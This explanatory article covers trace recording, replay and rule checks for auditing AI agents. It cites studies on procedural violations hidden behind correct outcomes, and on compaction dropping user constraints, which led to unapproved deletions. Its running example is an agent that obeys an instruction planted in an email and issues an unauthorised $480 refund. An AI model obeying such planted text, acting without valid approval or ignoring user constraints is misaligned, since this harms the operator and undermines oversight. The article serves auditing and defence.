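# Causal memory and deterministic oversight tools for tracing the decisions of AI agents

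## Agent runs, traces and the case for tracing them

Causal memory and deterministic oversight tools are software for working out what an AI agent did and whether it had permission to do it. The tools record an agent's steps, replay runs, link each action to the data and approval it was based on, and check the result against fixed rules. Most of the published evidence about them dates from 2026 and comes from small or synthetic studies.

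Policy documents already call for such records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names auditability as a principle for agents, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. In the European Union, Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events. That duty starts in December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*.

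### Agents, harnesses and traces

An agent is a language model and a harness running in a loop. The model is a program that takes in a text prompt, produces text in response and stops. It has no memory between calls and cannot open a database or send an email itself, but it can write a request in a set format for the harness to do so. This request is a tool call, and it contains a function name and arguments, for instance `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount. The harness is ordinary code that builds the prompt, calls the model, runs the requested tool, puts the result into the next prompt and decides when to stop.

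The vocabulary for agents is not yet settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, began with a conference-goer who had heard many explanations of "harness" and "scaffold" that did not agree. It reserves "scaffold" for the prompts and tool descriptions, but notes that several products use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense of "harness" suits tracing better, since any of the code around the model can change what the agent does.

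A run is one execution of an agent on a task, from the first input to the last action, and a trace is the stored record of a run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trace", "transcript" and "trajectory" interchangeably for the complete record of an attempt, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. It also distinguishes the trace from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its run by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

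### The refund run

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a message and issues a refund it should not have. Most of what follows uses an invented example adapted from that case, with the amounts, the house rule and the approval added. In the example, a company lets its support agent issue refunds, but under the house rule a refund above $100 needs a manager's approval for that order.

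1. The agent reads a customer's email, which contains a planted instruction to refund the order in full.
2. It looks up the order, which cost $480.
3. The model decides to refund.
4. It calls `issue_refund` for $480 and cites approval 42. A manager really did give approval 42, but for a different order.
5. It writes to the customer to confirm the refund.

The message in step 5 is polite and true. The $480 went out, and the payment is recorded in the payments database. A supervisor who reads only that message, or checks only that the money arrived, finds nothing wrong.

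### What the final reply leaves out

Mohammadi (2026) measured this problem in *trajectory-judge*, using a simulated support desk with a scripted agent that always follows procedure. Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs from the agent's correct ones, each with a single fault at a known step, and kept 100 clean runs for comparison. Four of the six fault types left the final reply unchanged, including a refund without the required eligibility check.

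A mid-sized language model then judged each run from the customer's request and the final reply alone. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults that had left the reply unchanged, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often, as would be expected, because its input was identical in both cases. When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

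As expected, a reviewer cannot find in a reply what is not there, and Mohammadi treats that part of the study as a control. The useful finding is that a reviewer with no ability to detect a fault can still have a respectable detection rate. Other results are less favorable to step-by-step review. When the fault was an invented promise added to the reply, the step-checking model caught one of the four wordings every time and the other three only once in 42 attempts. When Mohammadi let a model drive the agent for 60 episodes, the rule checker flagged 13, all for stopping too early, a fault that changes the reply. Although the checker could not detect two of the six fault types, this result suggests that silently skipped checks may be rarer in practice than in the testbed. The testbed was also limited to one synthetic desk, with two small models as judges.

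Evidence from more capable agents supports the same conclusion, with larger samples but less precise definitions. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail conversations that had scored them on whether the task ended correctly. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained at least one violation, with GPT-5 at the low end and Mistral-Large-3 at the high end. Mistral-Large-3's success rate on retail tasks fell from 68% to 16% when violations counted as failures. GPT-5 judged the runs, but the researchers read all 131 flagged airline cases themselves and confirmed about 94% of them.

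Those percentages should be discounted somewhat, because any breach disqualified a run, however slight, and the list of breaches included an unanswered question, which a reader of the conversation could spot without needing a trace. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports that 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect benchmark score broke at least one procedural rule, but the most frequent breach across that model's runs was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. It also reports that another model, o4-mini, changed customers' accounts seven times without checking who the customers were. All these models are now old, and the rates should not carry over to current ones, but a correct end state is still weak evidence of a correct procedure.

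Final scores also hide differences between failures. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of two coding agents that count equally as failures in a success rate, although one made a small syntax error and the other deleted an entire Git branch.

### Four questions about a run

If the supervisor does get the trace of the refund run, "What went wrong?" becomes at least four questions, which require different tools to answer.

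What happened? The trace lists five steps with their arguments, and with luck that is enough.

Rerunning the harness with the recorded answer to each model and tool call reproduces the $480 refund. Sending the same email to the live model may not produce the refund again, because model output varies from one run to the next.

Shah calls it a category error to blame the refund on step 4, the call that moved the money, because that call only carried out a decision the model had made one step earlier. The model made that decision after reading the email with the planted instruction. To find out how much the instruction mattered, someone has to remove it, let the agent continue from that point, and see how often the refund still happens.

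A manager did give a genuine approval, but it was for another order, so it doesn't show that this refund was authorised. Zhao describes a similar hypothetical case, in which an agent emails a document to an outside address after a confirmation in its chat window, although the server that issues permissions holds none for that email. Zhao requires an approval to be bound to the arguments of the action, such as the recipient and attachment of the email. For a refund, these would be the order and probably the amount.

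Answering one of the four questions doesn't necessarily settle the others. If approval 42 had covered the right order, the refund would have been authorised, but the planted instruction could still have caused it, and the company would surely want to know that. If the email had contained no planted instruction and the model had just used the wrong approval number by mistake, the refund would have been unauthorised even though no attacker was involved.

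*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest published counterpart, five questions for an auditor: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The list leaves out whether anyone can reproduce the run. Its question about responsibility concerns the chain from user to agent to tool, whereas an engineer looking for something to fix would ask about causes.

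### Two senses of "deterministic"

"Deterministic" is a common term in this field, and its two meanings are easy to confuse. A deterministic replay repeats a recorded run, with the same inputs at each point producing the same actions. A deterministic check tests a trace without calling a model and always gives the same result on the same trace.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) can both replay an agent's run and check it. It records the agent's calls to models and tools, then serves the recorded answers back, so a full replay makes no model calls. Its six recorded incidents replayed identically 20 times, though with simulated models instead of real ones. Developers write assertions about what the agent did, such as that the refund tool rejected an excessive amount, and plain code evaluates them against the replay. *GroundEval* (2026) offers checks without replay, scoring traces against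 fixed contracts without a language model as judge.

Neither faithful replay nor a fixed verdict makes the agent predictable. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, and faithful replay doesn't change that. A fixed verdict can also be wrong. For example, a rule that every refund above $100 must cite an approval number will wrongly pass the refund run every time the check is repeated.

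### Older tools behind the idea

Programmers have long wanted to replay past runs of their programs. *To Catch a Failure* (O'Callahan, Huey and colleagues) recounts how Mozilla's debugger rr began: some tests of the Firefox browser failed only rarely and unpredictably, and the team wanted to capture those failures when they occurred. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr in detail.

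The method works because processors are mostly deterministic. The tool rr records every input that crosses the boundary between a program and the operating system's kernel, along with everything unpredictable that happens inside the program, and later runs the program again with the recorded inputs. Replay restores the program's memory almost exactly, but it reproduces only the recorded results of the program's effects on files, not the effects themselves. On the workloads that mattered to its developers, the slowdown was less than a factor of two.

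Agent tools use the same scheme but place the recording boundary where the harness calls a model, a tool, a clock or anything else that may return a different result next time. During replay, the harness runs again, but the model's answers come from the record. rr's design assumes that the programs being recorded will not try to subvert the recording. That assumption is less safe for an agent, which may have followed instructions in a stranger's email.

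The other precursor of agent traces is the event log. A database keeps a write-ahead log, a list of changes that it stores before applying them, so that it can recover after a crash. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) proposes that agents log every tool call and file change in the same way. People often compare traces to flight recorders, and O'Callahan and colleagues list "black box" analysis of failures in deployed systems among the uses of replay.

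### The argument for tracing, in six premises

Alex Safonov, whose funding proposal on Manifund includes a "Causal Memory Layer", criticises safety evaluation for often finding a failure only in the final behaviour, without locating where it arose. The case for tracing is that an overseer with a good trace can establish what an agent did, what led it to do so and whether it had permission. This claim depends on six premises, which later sections examine in turn.

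1. The trace holds what matters. If the harness stored only tool calls, the planted instruction in the email is gone.
2. Replay is faithful. If the replayed agent behaves differently at step 3, its later steps are evidence about some other run.
3. Recorded links reflect real sources, authority or causes. The trace does link the refund to an approval, and in this case the link misleads.
4. The rules judge the trace correctly. "Cites an approval" and "cites an approval for this order" differ by three words and give opposite verdicts.
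5. The record is intact. Nobody has altered or dropped an entry, and that includes the agent and the people who run it.
6. People can understand the record. A five-step trace is easy reading; one with hundreds of steps may defeat a manager who has ten minutes.

The conclusion depends on six premises. If each had a 90% probability of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 53% of the time. This figure is just an illustration, and the premises are not independent, since a deleted entry damages both the first and the fifth. Some questions don't need all six premises. For example, someone can settle whether the refund had approval without replaying anything.

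Nian and colleagues propose a similar structure, with five conditions that they call jointly necessary for a defensible audit. They don't include faithful replay. They also don't make understanding a separate condition, because they think sufficiently complete records largely provide it, which seems optimistic for long runs. But their warning about the first premise is convincing. One missing field can make it impossible to tell whether a rule was followed, however many other events the log contains. If the company's trace stores "approval 42" without the order that the manager approved, nobody can tell from the trace whether the agent broke the house rule.

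## What a trace records and what it leaves out

A trace contains only what the recording software could reach. In the refund run, the planted instruction goes from the mail tool to the harness, then over the network to the software that runs the model. A company could record the run at any of these points and would get a different trace from each.

### Where to record

The most direct way to record a trace is to annotate the agent's code, so that the harness writes an entry each time it calls the model, runs a tool or looks up an approval. Annotations can capture anything the harness handles, but only where a programmer has added one, and every framework for building agents needs its own set. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes the engineering time for each new framework as substantial, and the annotations need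 updating when the framework changes. The open-source project, whose tracing standard is widely used, has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the result.

A network proxy, or gateway, sits between the agent and the model provider and records the traffic. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, lists what a gateway can observe: which model was requested and which one answered, delays, failures, token counts and routing. A gateway misses planning, retrieval and tool work inside the application, and any call that bypasses it. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, so the list of gaps is probably not exaggerated. In the refund run, a gateway that stores full requests would capture the planted instruction, because the harness copies the email into the prompt, and the model's request for a refund. But if the payment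 call doesn't go through the gateway, the only sign that the refund went out would be the tool result in the next prompt.

OpenTelemetry (2026) has also released version 1.0.0 of a recorder that works at the operating-system level. It captures metrics and traces from running Linux applications without changes to their source code, starting with request rates, errors, delays and the dependencies between services. It might record a script that the agent wrote and ran itself, which annotations in the harness could miss. But it gives approvals no special status, and the $480 refund would look much like any other request to the payments service.

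The last option is the serving engine, the software that runs the model. NVIDIA's *Agent Tracing* describes how an engine called Dynamo records each request's model, timing and token counts, and the name and ID of every tool the model asked for. The trace omits tool arguments by design, so the refund run's trace would contain `issue_refund` but neither the $480 nor approval 42. NVIDIA describes the output as "best-effort profiling data, not an audit log" and offers a separate audit output for the full text. A company that rents its model from a provider usually has no access to this layer.

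A company can combine several recorders if their entries share an identifier. With Dynamo, the harness has to attach a session ID to every model call, so even this method depends partly on the agent's code.

### Spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

Many tracing tools store a run as spans. A span records one operation's name, start and end times, attributes and usually a link to the parent span that contains it. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the resulting tree for a coding assistant. The top `invoke_agent` span contains a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call.

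The refund run would produce a tree of the same shape. The spans for reading the email and issuing the refund would both be children of `invoke_agent`, with no link between them. A parent link shows that one operation took place inside another, which is useful for finding a slow step but of little use for working out which data went into a decision.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts OpenTelemetry, declared the project as a whole ready for widespread production use in May (*Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation*, 2026). Its conventions for generative AI, which define the names and meanings of attributes, are less settled. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to them in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the attribute that identifies the model provider. In June, the project moved these conventions to their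 own repository. Wang reports that the repository still had "Development" status and no official release on August 21.

This matters for audits because old and new names are both in use. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says that existing recorders built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep their old output by default. An auditor who searches two agents' traces for the same attribute name may therefore find it in only one and wrongly conclude that the other contains no such information.

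The default settings leave a bigger gap. Because prompts and tool arguments can contain sensitive data, the default trace includes only metadata such as model names, token counts and durations. The trace of the refund run therefore omits the email text, the amount and the approval number. Users can switch on content capture, which adds the full messages, tool arguments and results, though a recorder may still filter or truncate them.

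With content capture on, the trace's message text would include the planted instruction and "approval 42". But the published list of agent-span attributes, as it stood before the move, had no field for an approval, how far to trust a source, or what the harness dropped when it shortened the history. A reader would have to infer these from the messages, and a deterministic check would have little to test.

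### Four stores and eight transfers

In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) propose a trace with such fields. They argue that many failures happen when the harness moves information from one place to another, and that current traces leave out the information being moved. Their harness therefore writes a record at every transfer.

An agent's state can be divided into four stores. The working context is the prompt, together with the cache that the model server keeps for it. Session history is the full transcript of one run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files, web pages or a payments system. Persistent memory holds notes that last from one run to the next. The harness also keeps approvals and the audit log separately, where the agent cannot change them.

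Information moves between these stores, or on to another agent, in eight ways.

| Transfer | What the harness does | What it should record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Puts a tool result, page or file into the prompt | Source, trust and sensitivity labels, hash of the content, the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly | Loads rule files, tool descriptions and memories into the prompt | Hashes of each, and which written rules have a control that enforces them |
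| Compaction | Replaces older turns with a summary or placeholder | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped, pointer to the full transcript |
| Memory write | Saves an entry for later runs | Sources, labels, writer, result of any verification |
| Consolidation | Merges memory entries | Sources, authority label, entries replaced or revoked |
| Action | Runs a tool that changes the environment | Tool, arguments, origin of the inputs, approval, number of times used, time |
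| Rollback | Restores an earlier state | Snapshot and cache identifiers, effects that had already gone out |
| Delegation | Gives a task to another agent | Task, inputs, permissions passed on, result returned |

A transfer can go wrong by admitting unchecked content, as when the harness puts a stranger's email into the prompt and the model treats it as an order. It can also lose information in a rewrite, such as when a summary omits a user's instruction. Or it can restore a state incompletely, for example by resetting the files but leaving the model server's cache of the abandoned turns in place.

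All eight transfers use one record format, which has six parts:

1. the type of transfer, the step, the session, the time and a hash of the previous record, which helps to expose later tampering;
2. the component that acted, the person or organisation responsible, the permission in force, and the approval's ID and number of uses;
3. identifiers, hashes and labels for each piece of content that went in;
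4. the same for each piece that came out, with pointers to the full text;
5. the checks that ran, their results, whether each one used a model, and the user constraints still in force;
6. for actions and rollbacks, the snapshots of the environment, transcript and memory, tied to the server's cache.

When an output of one transfer appears as an input to another, an auditor can use the identifiers to follow the content backwards through the run, even across sessions. Harness code writes these records because the model's own account of what it read or why it acted may be inaccurate.

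Most of the checks are deterministic, such as comparing the hash of a rule file or looking for an order number before and after compaction. Shah and Kathrotia use a model to check whether a summary has kept a user's instruction in other words, which is harder to test. Their design assumes that an attacker controls some of what the agent reads but not the harness. They leave open how to handle an agent that acts through an unlogged channel.

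### The refund run in both formats

The table shows what a plain tool-call log and a set of transfer records might contain for the refund run, assuming the mailbox, order database and reply are all tools and the refund covered by approval 42 has already been sent.

| Step | Tool-call log | Transfer records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the email | `read_email`, message number | Observation: text from an outside sender, untrusted, hash and pointer to the full message |
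| 2. Looks up the order | `get_order`, order number | Observation: order record from the company database, trusted, $480 |
| 3. Decides to refund | Nothing | Nothing |
| 4. Issues the refund | `issue_refund`, $480, approval 42 | Action: same arguments, inputs traced to the email and the order, approval 42, second use |
| 5. Writes to the customer | `send_email`, text of the reply | Action: same text, inputs traced to the refund result |

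The tool-call log shows a supervisor that the agent read a message and later refunded $480 with an approval number. The transfer records also show that untrusted text was among the inputs to the refund and that the agent had used the approval before, either of which would justify a closer look.

Shah and Kathrotia's format for transfer records has a place for an approval's ID and its number of uses, but they don't mention recording which order the approval covers, so a reader could mistake the second use for a retry. The records also can't show whether the email caused the refund. The decision isn't recorded as a transfer and appears only through the action that follows.

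### A failure that crosses two sessions

Shah and Kathrotia use a longer example to show what the links are for. An agent reads a web page that contains an embedded instruction. The page is so long that it triggers compaction, and the summary drops a constraint that the user had set. The harness then saves content from the page to memory. In a later session, the harness loads that memory into the prompt, and the agent takes a prohibited action. The harness then rolls back the workspace, but the model server keeps its state from the session.

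A tool-call log of the later session would show a prohibited action with no obvious source, because the untrusted page belongs to an earlier session. With transfer records, an auditor can follow the action's inputs back to the loaded memory, then to the memory write, and then to the page. The compaction record shows the lost constraint, and the rollback record shows that nobody tied the restored workspace to a fresh cache.

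### The test on 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia built a recorder in Python and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were clean, though they included approved privileged actions, compactions and rollbacks that a crude check might flag. The other half had injected faults, 20 runs for each of six types: planted instructions with a forged source, constraints dropped during compaction, memories that lost the limits on their authority, approvals reused after a rollback, incomplete rollbacks, and violations by a sub-agent.

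| What the trace contained | Faulty runs caught | Clean runs flagged | Correct step named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry lifecycle spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, deterministic checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The spans did badly on clean runs because they had no lasting record of approvals, so approved actions looked suspicious. The deterministic checks missed ten runs, all of them constraint drops in which the summary reworded the text without losing any identifier. The model-based check caught eight of those ten.

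Shah and Kathrotia also removed parts of the record and measured how often they could still name the faulty step. Accuracy was 98.3% with the full record, 48.3% without the links between inputs and outputs, 65.0% without approvals and cache identifiers, and 83.3% without the before-and-after comparison of rewritten text.

These figures look less impressive as run counts. The three removals reduced the number of correct runs by 60, 40 and 18, which adds up to exactly the 118 correct runs with the full record. With 20 runs per fault type, each type seems to have depended on only one part of the record. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the recorder, so the test mostly confirms that the recorder has a field for every fault they thought of. They acknowledge that broader evaluation on live agents is still needed, and that nobody has measured how well the model-based check works on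 real failures.

The comparison is still useful for judging the weaker formats. A tool-call log cannot show that a summary dropped a constraint, no matter who designs the test. Spans are more flexible because a team can add its own attributes to them. Shah and Kathrotia note that existing tracing systems could carry their records as spans, but the standard lacks an agreed set of fields for such records.

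### What compaction does to instructions

The test doesn't measure how often such faults occur in practice, but there is some evidence for compaction. When a run approaches the limit of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, the harness usually asks a model to summarise the work so far and continues from the summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects side constraints, which are instructions about how to do a task.

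In the opening experiment, an agent reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete, under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, when the user only told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary produced by compaction had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so losing the text was not the whole problem.

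In the larger tests, the summarising methods kept 17% of the constraints on average. That figure probably overstates the loss in ordinary use, because the constraints were inserted into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the chat histories were made by joining about 128 separate conversations. One model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the case. But no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks.

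Results from real sessions are milder. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 sessions between people and coding agents and found that summaries kept about 81% of the users' constraints. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but about 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can recover instructions about what to build from its own files, but a rule such as "don't touch the billing code" may exist only in the conversation.

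The loss also grows with repeated summaries. In one benchmark whose prompt contained three rules against cheating, about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. Newer models have since replaced both. Salle and colleagues found that cheating began before the first summary, so forgotten rules can't explain why it started.

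An auditor can easily misread a run in which a summary dropped an instruction. Suppose the refund agent's manager had written "no refunds without asking me" at the start of a long session, and the summary left it out. An auditor who reads the full transcript will see the instruction followed by the refund, and conclude that the agent ignored its manager. If the auditor reads only the prompt from step 3, where the instruction is missing, they may conclude that the manager never gave it. Finding the right explanation requires both texts, or a record of what the summary removed. OpenTelemetry's optional message capture can provide the prompts, but the auditor would have to compare them to notice the loss.

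Wang and colleagues also tested a fix in which a small model reads only the user's messages, keeps a separate list of constraints, and attaches it to each summary. This preserved over 90% of the constraints. Shah and Kathrotia's compaction check relies on the same kind of list, so keeping one would help both the agent and the auditor.

### When the deciding value is missing

A trace can contain every message and still lack the fact that determined the outcome. *Reckon*, an open-source recorder for automated decisions, includes a demonstration of this in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Three runs stored the same rationale word for word but ended in two different outcomes. A threshold in the code made the difference, and it appears nowhere in the 12,286 bytes that LangGraph saved.

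The refund run could have the same problem. Suppose the harness blocks any refund above a limit in a settings file, and somebody raises that limit from $100 to $500 during a sale. The harness would block an unapproved $480 refund before the change but allow it during the sale. The trace might contain the same email, order and model reasoning in both cases. An auditor who knows only today's limit could blame the agent for a refund that the company's settings allowed at the time.

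*Reckon* reports a similar result for Open Policy Agent, a program that applies written access rules and logs its decisions. Two log entries with identical input, rule version and software version had opposite outcomes, and nothing in the log explained why. The tool's developer constructed these probes to show a gap, so they establish that it can occur but not how often. Shah and Kathrotia's format would narrow the gap because it includes check results and hashes of rule files, but both could miss a number in ordinary code or settings.

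*Reckon* stores the value that the code compared, the limit it used and where that limit came from. To determine whether a looser rule would have changed the decision, it also needs a record of the options the agent rejected. It does not certify answers about what would have happened after a changed decision, because later events might also have been different.

### What recording costs

Storing all this takes little time or space as long as it is text. In Shah and Kathrotia's measurements, seven of the eight kinds of transfer record took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds to write. The eighth, compaction, took 81.6 microseconds because the recorder compares identifiers across turns. The average record was 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would need about half a megabyte. These figures cover only the deterministic part. A model-based check adds a model call, which takes far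 longer, and the full text behind the hashes needs its own storage.

Agents that operate a screen take more storage to record. Screenshots for a thousand transfers can take hundreds of megabytes or more, and the harness can't fetch them again because the screen has changed. Storing only a hash would save space, but an auditor couldn't use it to see a misleading pop-up that the agent clicked. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping cropped regions or only the differences between frames, and removing personal data before archiving.

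Memory also limits what the company can delete. If the refund agent saved a note from the customer's email, the company has to keep the original email for as long as the note exists. Otherwise, a later action that relied on the note can be traced only to a hash of the deleted email.

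## Recording a run and replaying it

If a trace records the response to every model and tool call, an engineer can use it to run the agent again. Tool makers call this replay, but they use the word for several operations that provide different evidence. In *agentrr*, a debugger for agents, replay makes no live model calls and runs no tools, so replaying a refund doesn't issue another. LangChain's *Use time-travel*, a guide to LangGraph, warns that LangGraph's replay calls the model and outside services again. An engineer who used it to replay the refund run from just before step 4 might send the customer a second $480.

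### Four operations called replay

| Operation | What runs again | Where the model's answers come from | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading back the log | Nothing | The record | What did the agent do? |
| Full replay | The harness | The record | Does this code, given these answers, take the recorded actions? |
| Partial replay | The harness, with chosen boundaries live | The record, unless the model is one of the live boundaries | Would the changed code have stopped this? |
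| Fork | Everything after a chosen point | The live model, from that point on | What might the agent do from here? |

The log can be read back without a working copy of the agent. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder with five "replay modes", three of which only read the record. One of them, called "exact", only reports whether the run meets the conditions for exact reproduction.

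If the harness takes different actions in a full replay, either the code has changed or something is missing from the trace. For example, if the $480 refund went through only because of a temporary sale limit, the harness would block it on a replay after the sale, and the recorded answer from `issue_refund` would go unused. The engineer would learn that the refund depended on a setting missing from the trace. But a successful full replay can't show that the model would make the same decision again, because the model doesn't run during the replay.

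An engineer who has repaired a tool can use partial replay to test it on the incident that exposed the fault. A fork is better suited to questions about the model's behaviour, such as whether it would still refund the order if the email had contained no instruction.

### How record and replay works

Most of these tools follow the same procedure.

1. During the original run, a recorder intercepts each call that crosses a boundary and stores the request.
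2. It passes the request on, stores the answer or error, and hands the answer to the harness.
3. To begin a replay, the engineer restarts the harness with the same task, starting state and settings.
4. When the harness reaches a boundary, the replay tool intercepts the request and looks for a matching record.
5. If it finds one, it returns the stored answer without contacting the model or tool.
6. If it finds none, it stops and reports where.

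For a partial replay, the engineer exempts some boundaries from steps 4 to 6 and lets them run live. For a fork, the tool stops serving records at the chosen point.

The recording also has to survive a crash, since crashed runs are often the ones worth replaying. The agentrr debugger writes each event to disk before the agent acts on it, so if the run stops suddenly, the log ends early but has no gaps. The starting state in step 3 is easy to overlook. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) stores it in a bundle with the task, the configuration, the boundary records, the order of events and a graph of the dependencies between events.

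*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed list of responses isn't enough if the agent makes different requests, so every replay needs a rule for requests that match nothing in the recording. The safest rule is to stop. If the tool forwarded unmatched requests to the live service instead, a small code change could turn a replay of the refund run into a real payment. NovaFabric stops by default, and it also treats a recorded response left unused at the end as a mismatch. Its permissive setting continues after mismatches, but the operator must still separately permit any unmatched tool call that changes data.

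After a mismatch, the engineer needs to find where the two runs diverged. Pal's *Retrace* offers a comparison that finds the first difference between two recorded runs and classifies it, for example as changed model output or a tool error.

### How matching goes wrong

Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* suggests recording an expensive task once and then running a hundred versions of the agent against the recording for free. If a version changes the prompt, the recorded answer is still a reply to the original prompt. The matching rule in step 4 determines whether anyone notices the mismatch.

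#### Matching by order

The simplest way to replay a run is to answer requests with the records in the order they were stored. If a programmer adds a fraud lookup before the order lookup, the fraud lookup receives the order's details, and every later request also gets the wrong answer. To prevent this, agentrr compares each request with the next expected one and stops at the first difference.

Two parallel tool calls may reach the recorder in either order, so a replay can stop even though nothing has changed. The current version of agentrr doesn't support concurrent agents.

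A tool that checks the order of requests may still not check everything in each one. Temporal, a system for running long business processes, compares the sequence of commands that the code issues with the stored history. But changing a task's arguments has no effect if the history already contains the command, according to *Workflow Determinism*, a post on Temporal's community forum. If a programmer corrected a refund from $480 to $48, the replay would still return the result of the $480 refund.

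#### Matching by name and count

Chronicle gives each boundary a name and numbers its calls, so during replay the third call to `agent` receives the third answer recorded under that name. If an extra loop or a dropped retry changes the number of calls, the replay stops.

This check misses a reordering if the count for each name stays the same, as Chawla and Koul acknowledge. New code that issued the refund before looking up the order would pass. They suggest adding a digest of the call order, which would add little overhead, but the version they tested doesn't have one. Counting calls also can't detect changes to their arguments.

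#### Matching by request key

During replay, the tool computes a request key from the content of each request and returns the record with the same key. This works with parallel calls, but finding the right record depends on what goes into the key.

VCR, a library that records web requests for software tests, matches requests to recordings by HTTP method and address alone by default. That is usually enough to identify a web page, but it works poorly for a hosted model because a harness typically sends every prompt to the same address with the same method. The model call that decides on the refund and the one that writes the confirmation would then share a key. In *Server replay with POST*, a user of the proxy mitmproxy describes getting recorded answers in their original order, regardless of what the new requests contained.

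A key computed from the whole request can be too strict. If the prompt includes the current time, no later request will match. The tool can leave out such fields, but the time may determine whether an approval has expired. A key computed from the request alone also can't distinguish identical requests that received different answers. If the agent checks a payment twice and gets "pending" and then "paid", the tool must also track the order of the requests.

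Luan and colleagues require both the position and the normalised content of a request to match. This should catch most wrong answers, though it will also stop some replays over harmless edits. That seems preferable for an investigation, because an engineer can look into an unnecessary stop but may never notice a wrong answer.

### agrepl and what a fidelity of 1.0 means

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes agrepl, a command-line tool. The user starts the agent through agrepl, which records each exchange through a network proxy. On replay, agrepl runs the original command again, uses request keys to match each request to a recorded response, and blocks all outgoing network traffic. The agent's code needs no changes, and the project page lists Python, Node and Go among the languages agrepl works with.

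Mudasiru ran 250 replays across five workloads and reports a replay fidelity of 100%. The median time per step fell by 98.3%, as expected when replay uses stored answers instead of waiting for a remote service.

No live model took part in these replays, so the fidelity figure measures how well agrepl can give a restarted agent its recorded answers, not whether the model would repeat its decisions. The 250 replays also came from only five workloads, so they test a much narrower range of behavior than replays of 250 different runs would.

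Like a gateway, agrepl's proxy can't record anything that stays inside the machine. If the refund agent kept approvals in a local file, the recording wouldn't show what the file contained during the original run.

### Chronicle and cut-point replay

Chronicle instead records function calls. A developer adds a one-line annotation to each function that calls the model, runs a tool or selects the next step in the run. Every call to an annotated function produces an envelope, an unchangeable record of the call's input and output, with details such as the model version and sampling settings.

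The envelope doesn't record what happens inside the function, so replay is faithful only if the output depends only on the recorded input. A function that reads a clock or a database doesn't meet that condition. If the developer forgets to annotate an unpredictable function, it runs live during the replay, and the count check doesn't detect this.

Cut-point replay is Chronicle's version of partial replay. The developer chooses which calls run live with new code, and Chronicle serves the others from their envelopes. In the conference talk *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It*, Chawla and Koul (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to sell about $1,000 of stock. The model puts 1000 in the field for the number of shares, and the tool sells 1,000 shares at $190 each. If the developer asked the model again, it might produce a correct order, which would not test whether the tool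 can stop a bad one. Cut-point replay runs the repaired tool on the recorded bad order, and the test passes if the tool blocks the sale.

Chawla and Koul built a benchmark from six incidents of this type, including a refund whose amount came from the order number, an email sent to too many people and the deletion of a production file. Each run consists of a model call, a tool call and another model call. In all six cases, the test failed the original tool and passed the repaired one, and none of the 30 unrelated rewordings made it fail. Because Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, they treat these results only as confirmation that the mechanism works.

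#### The altered tools

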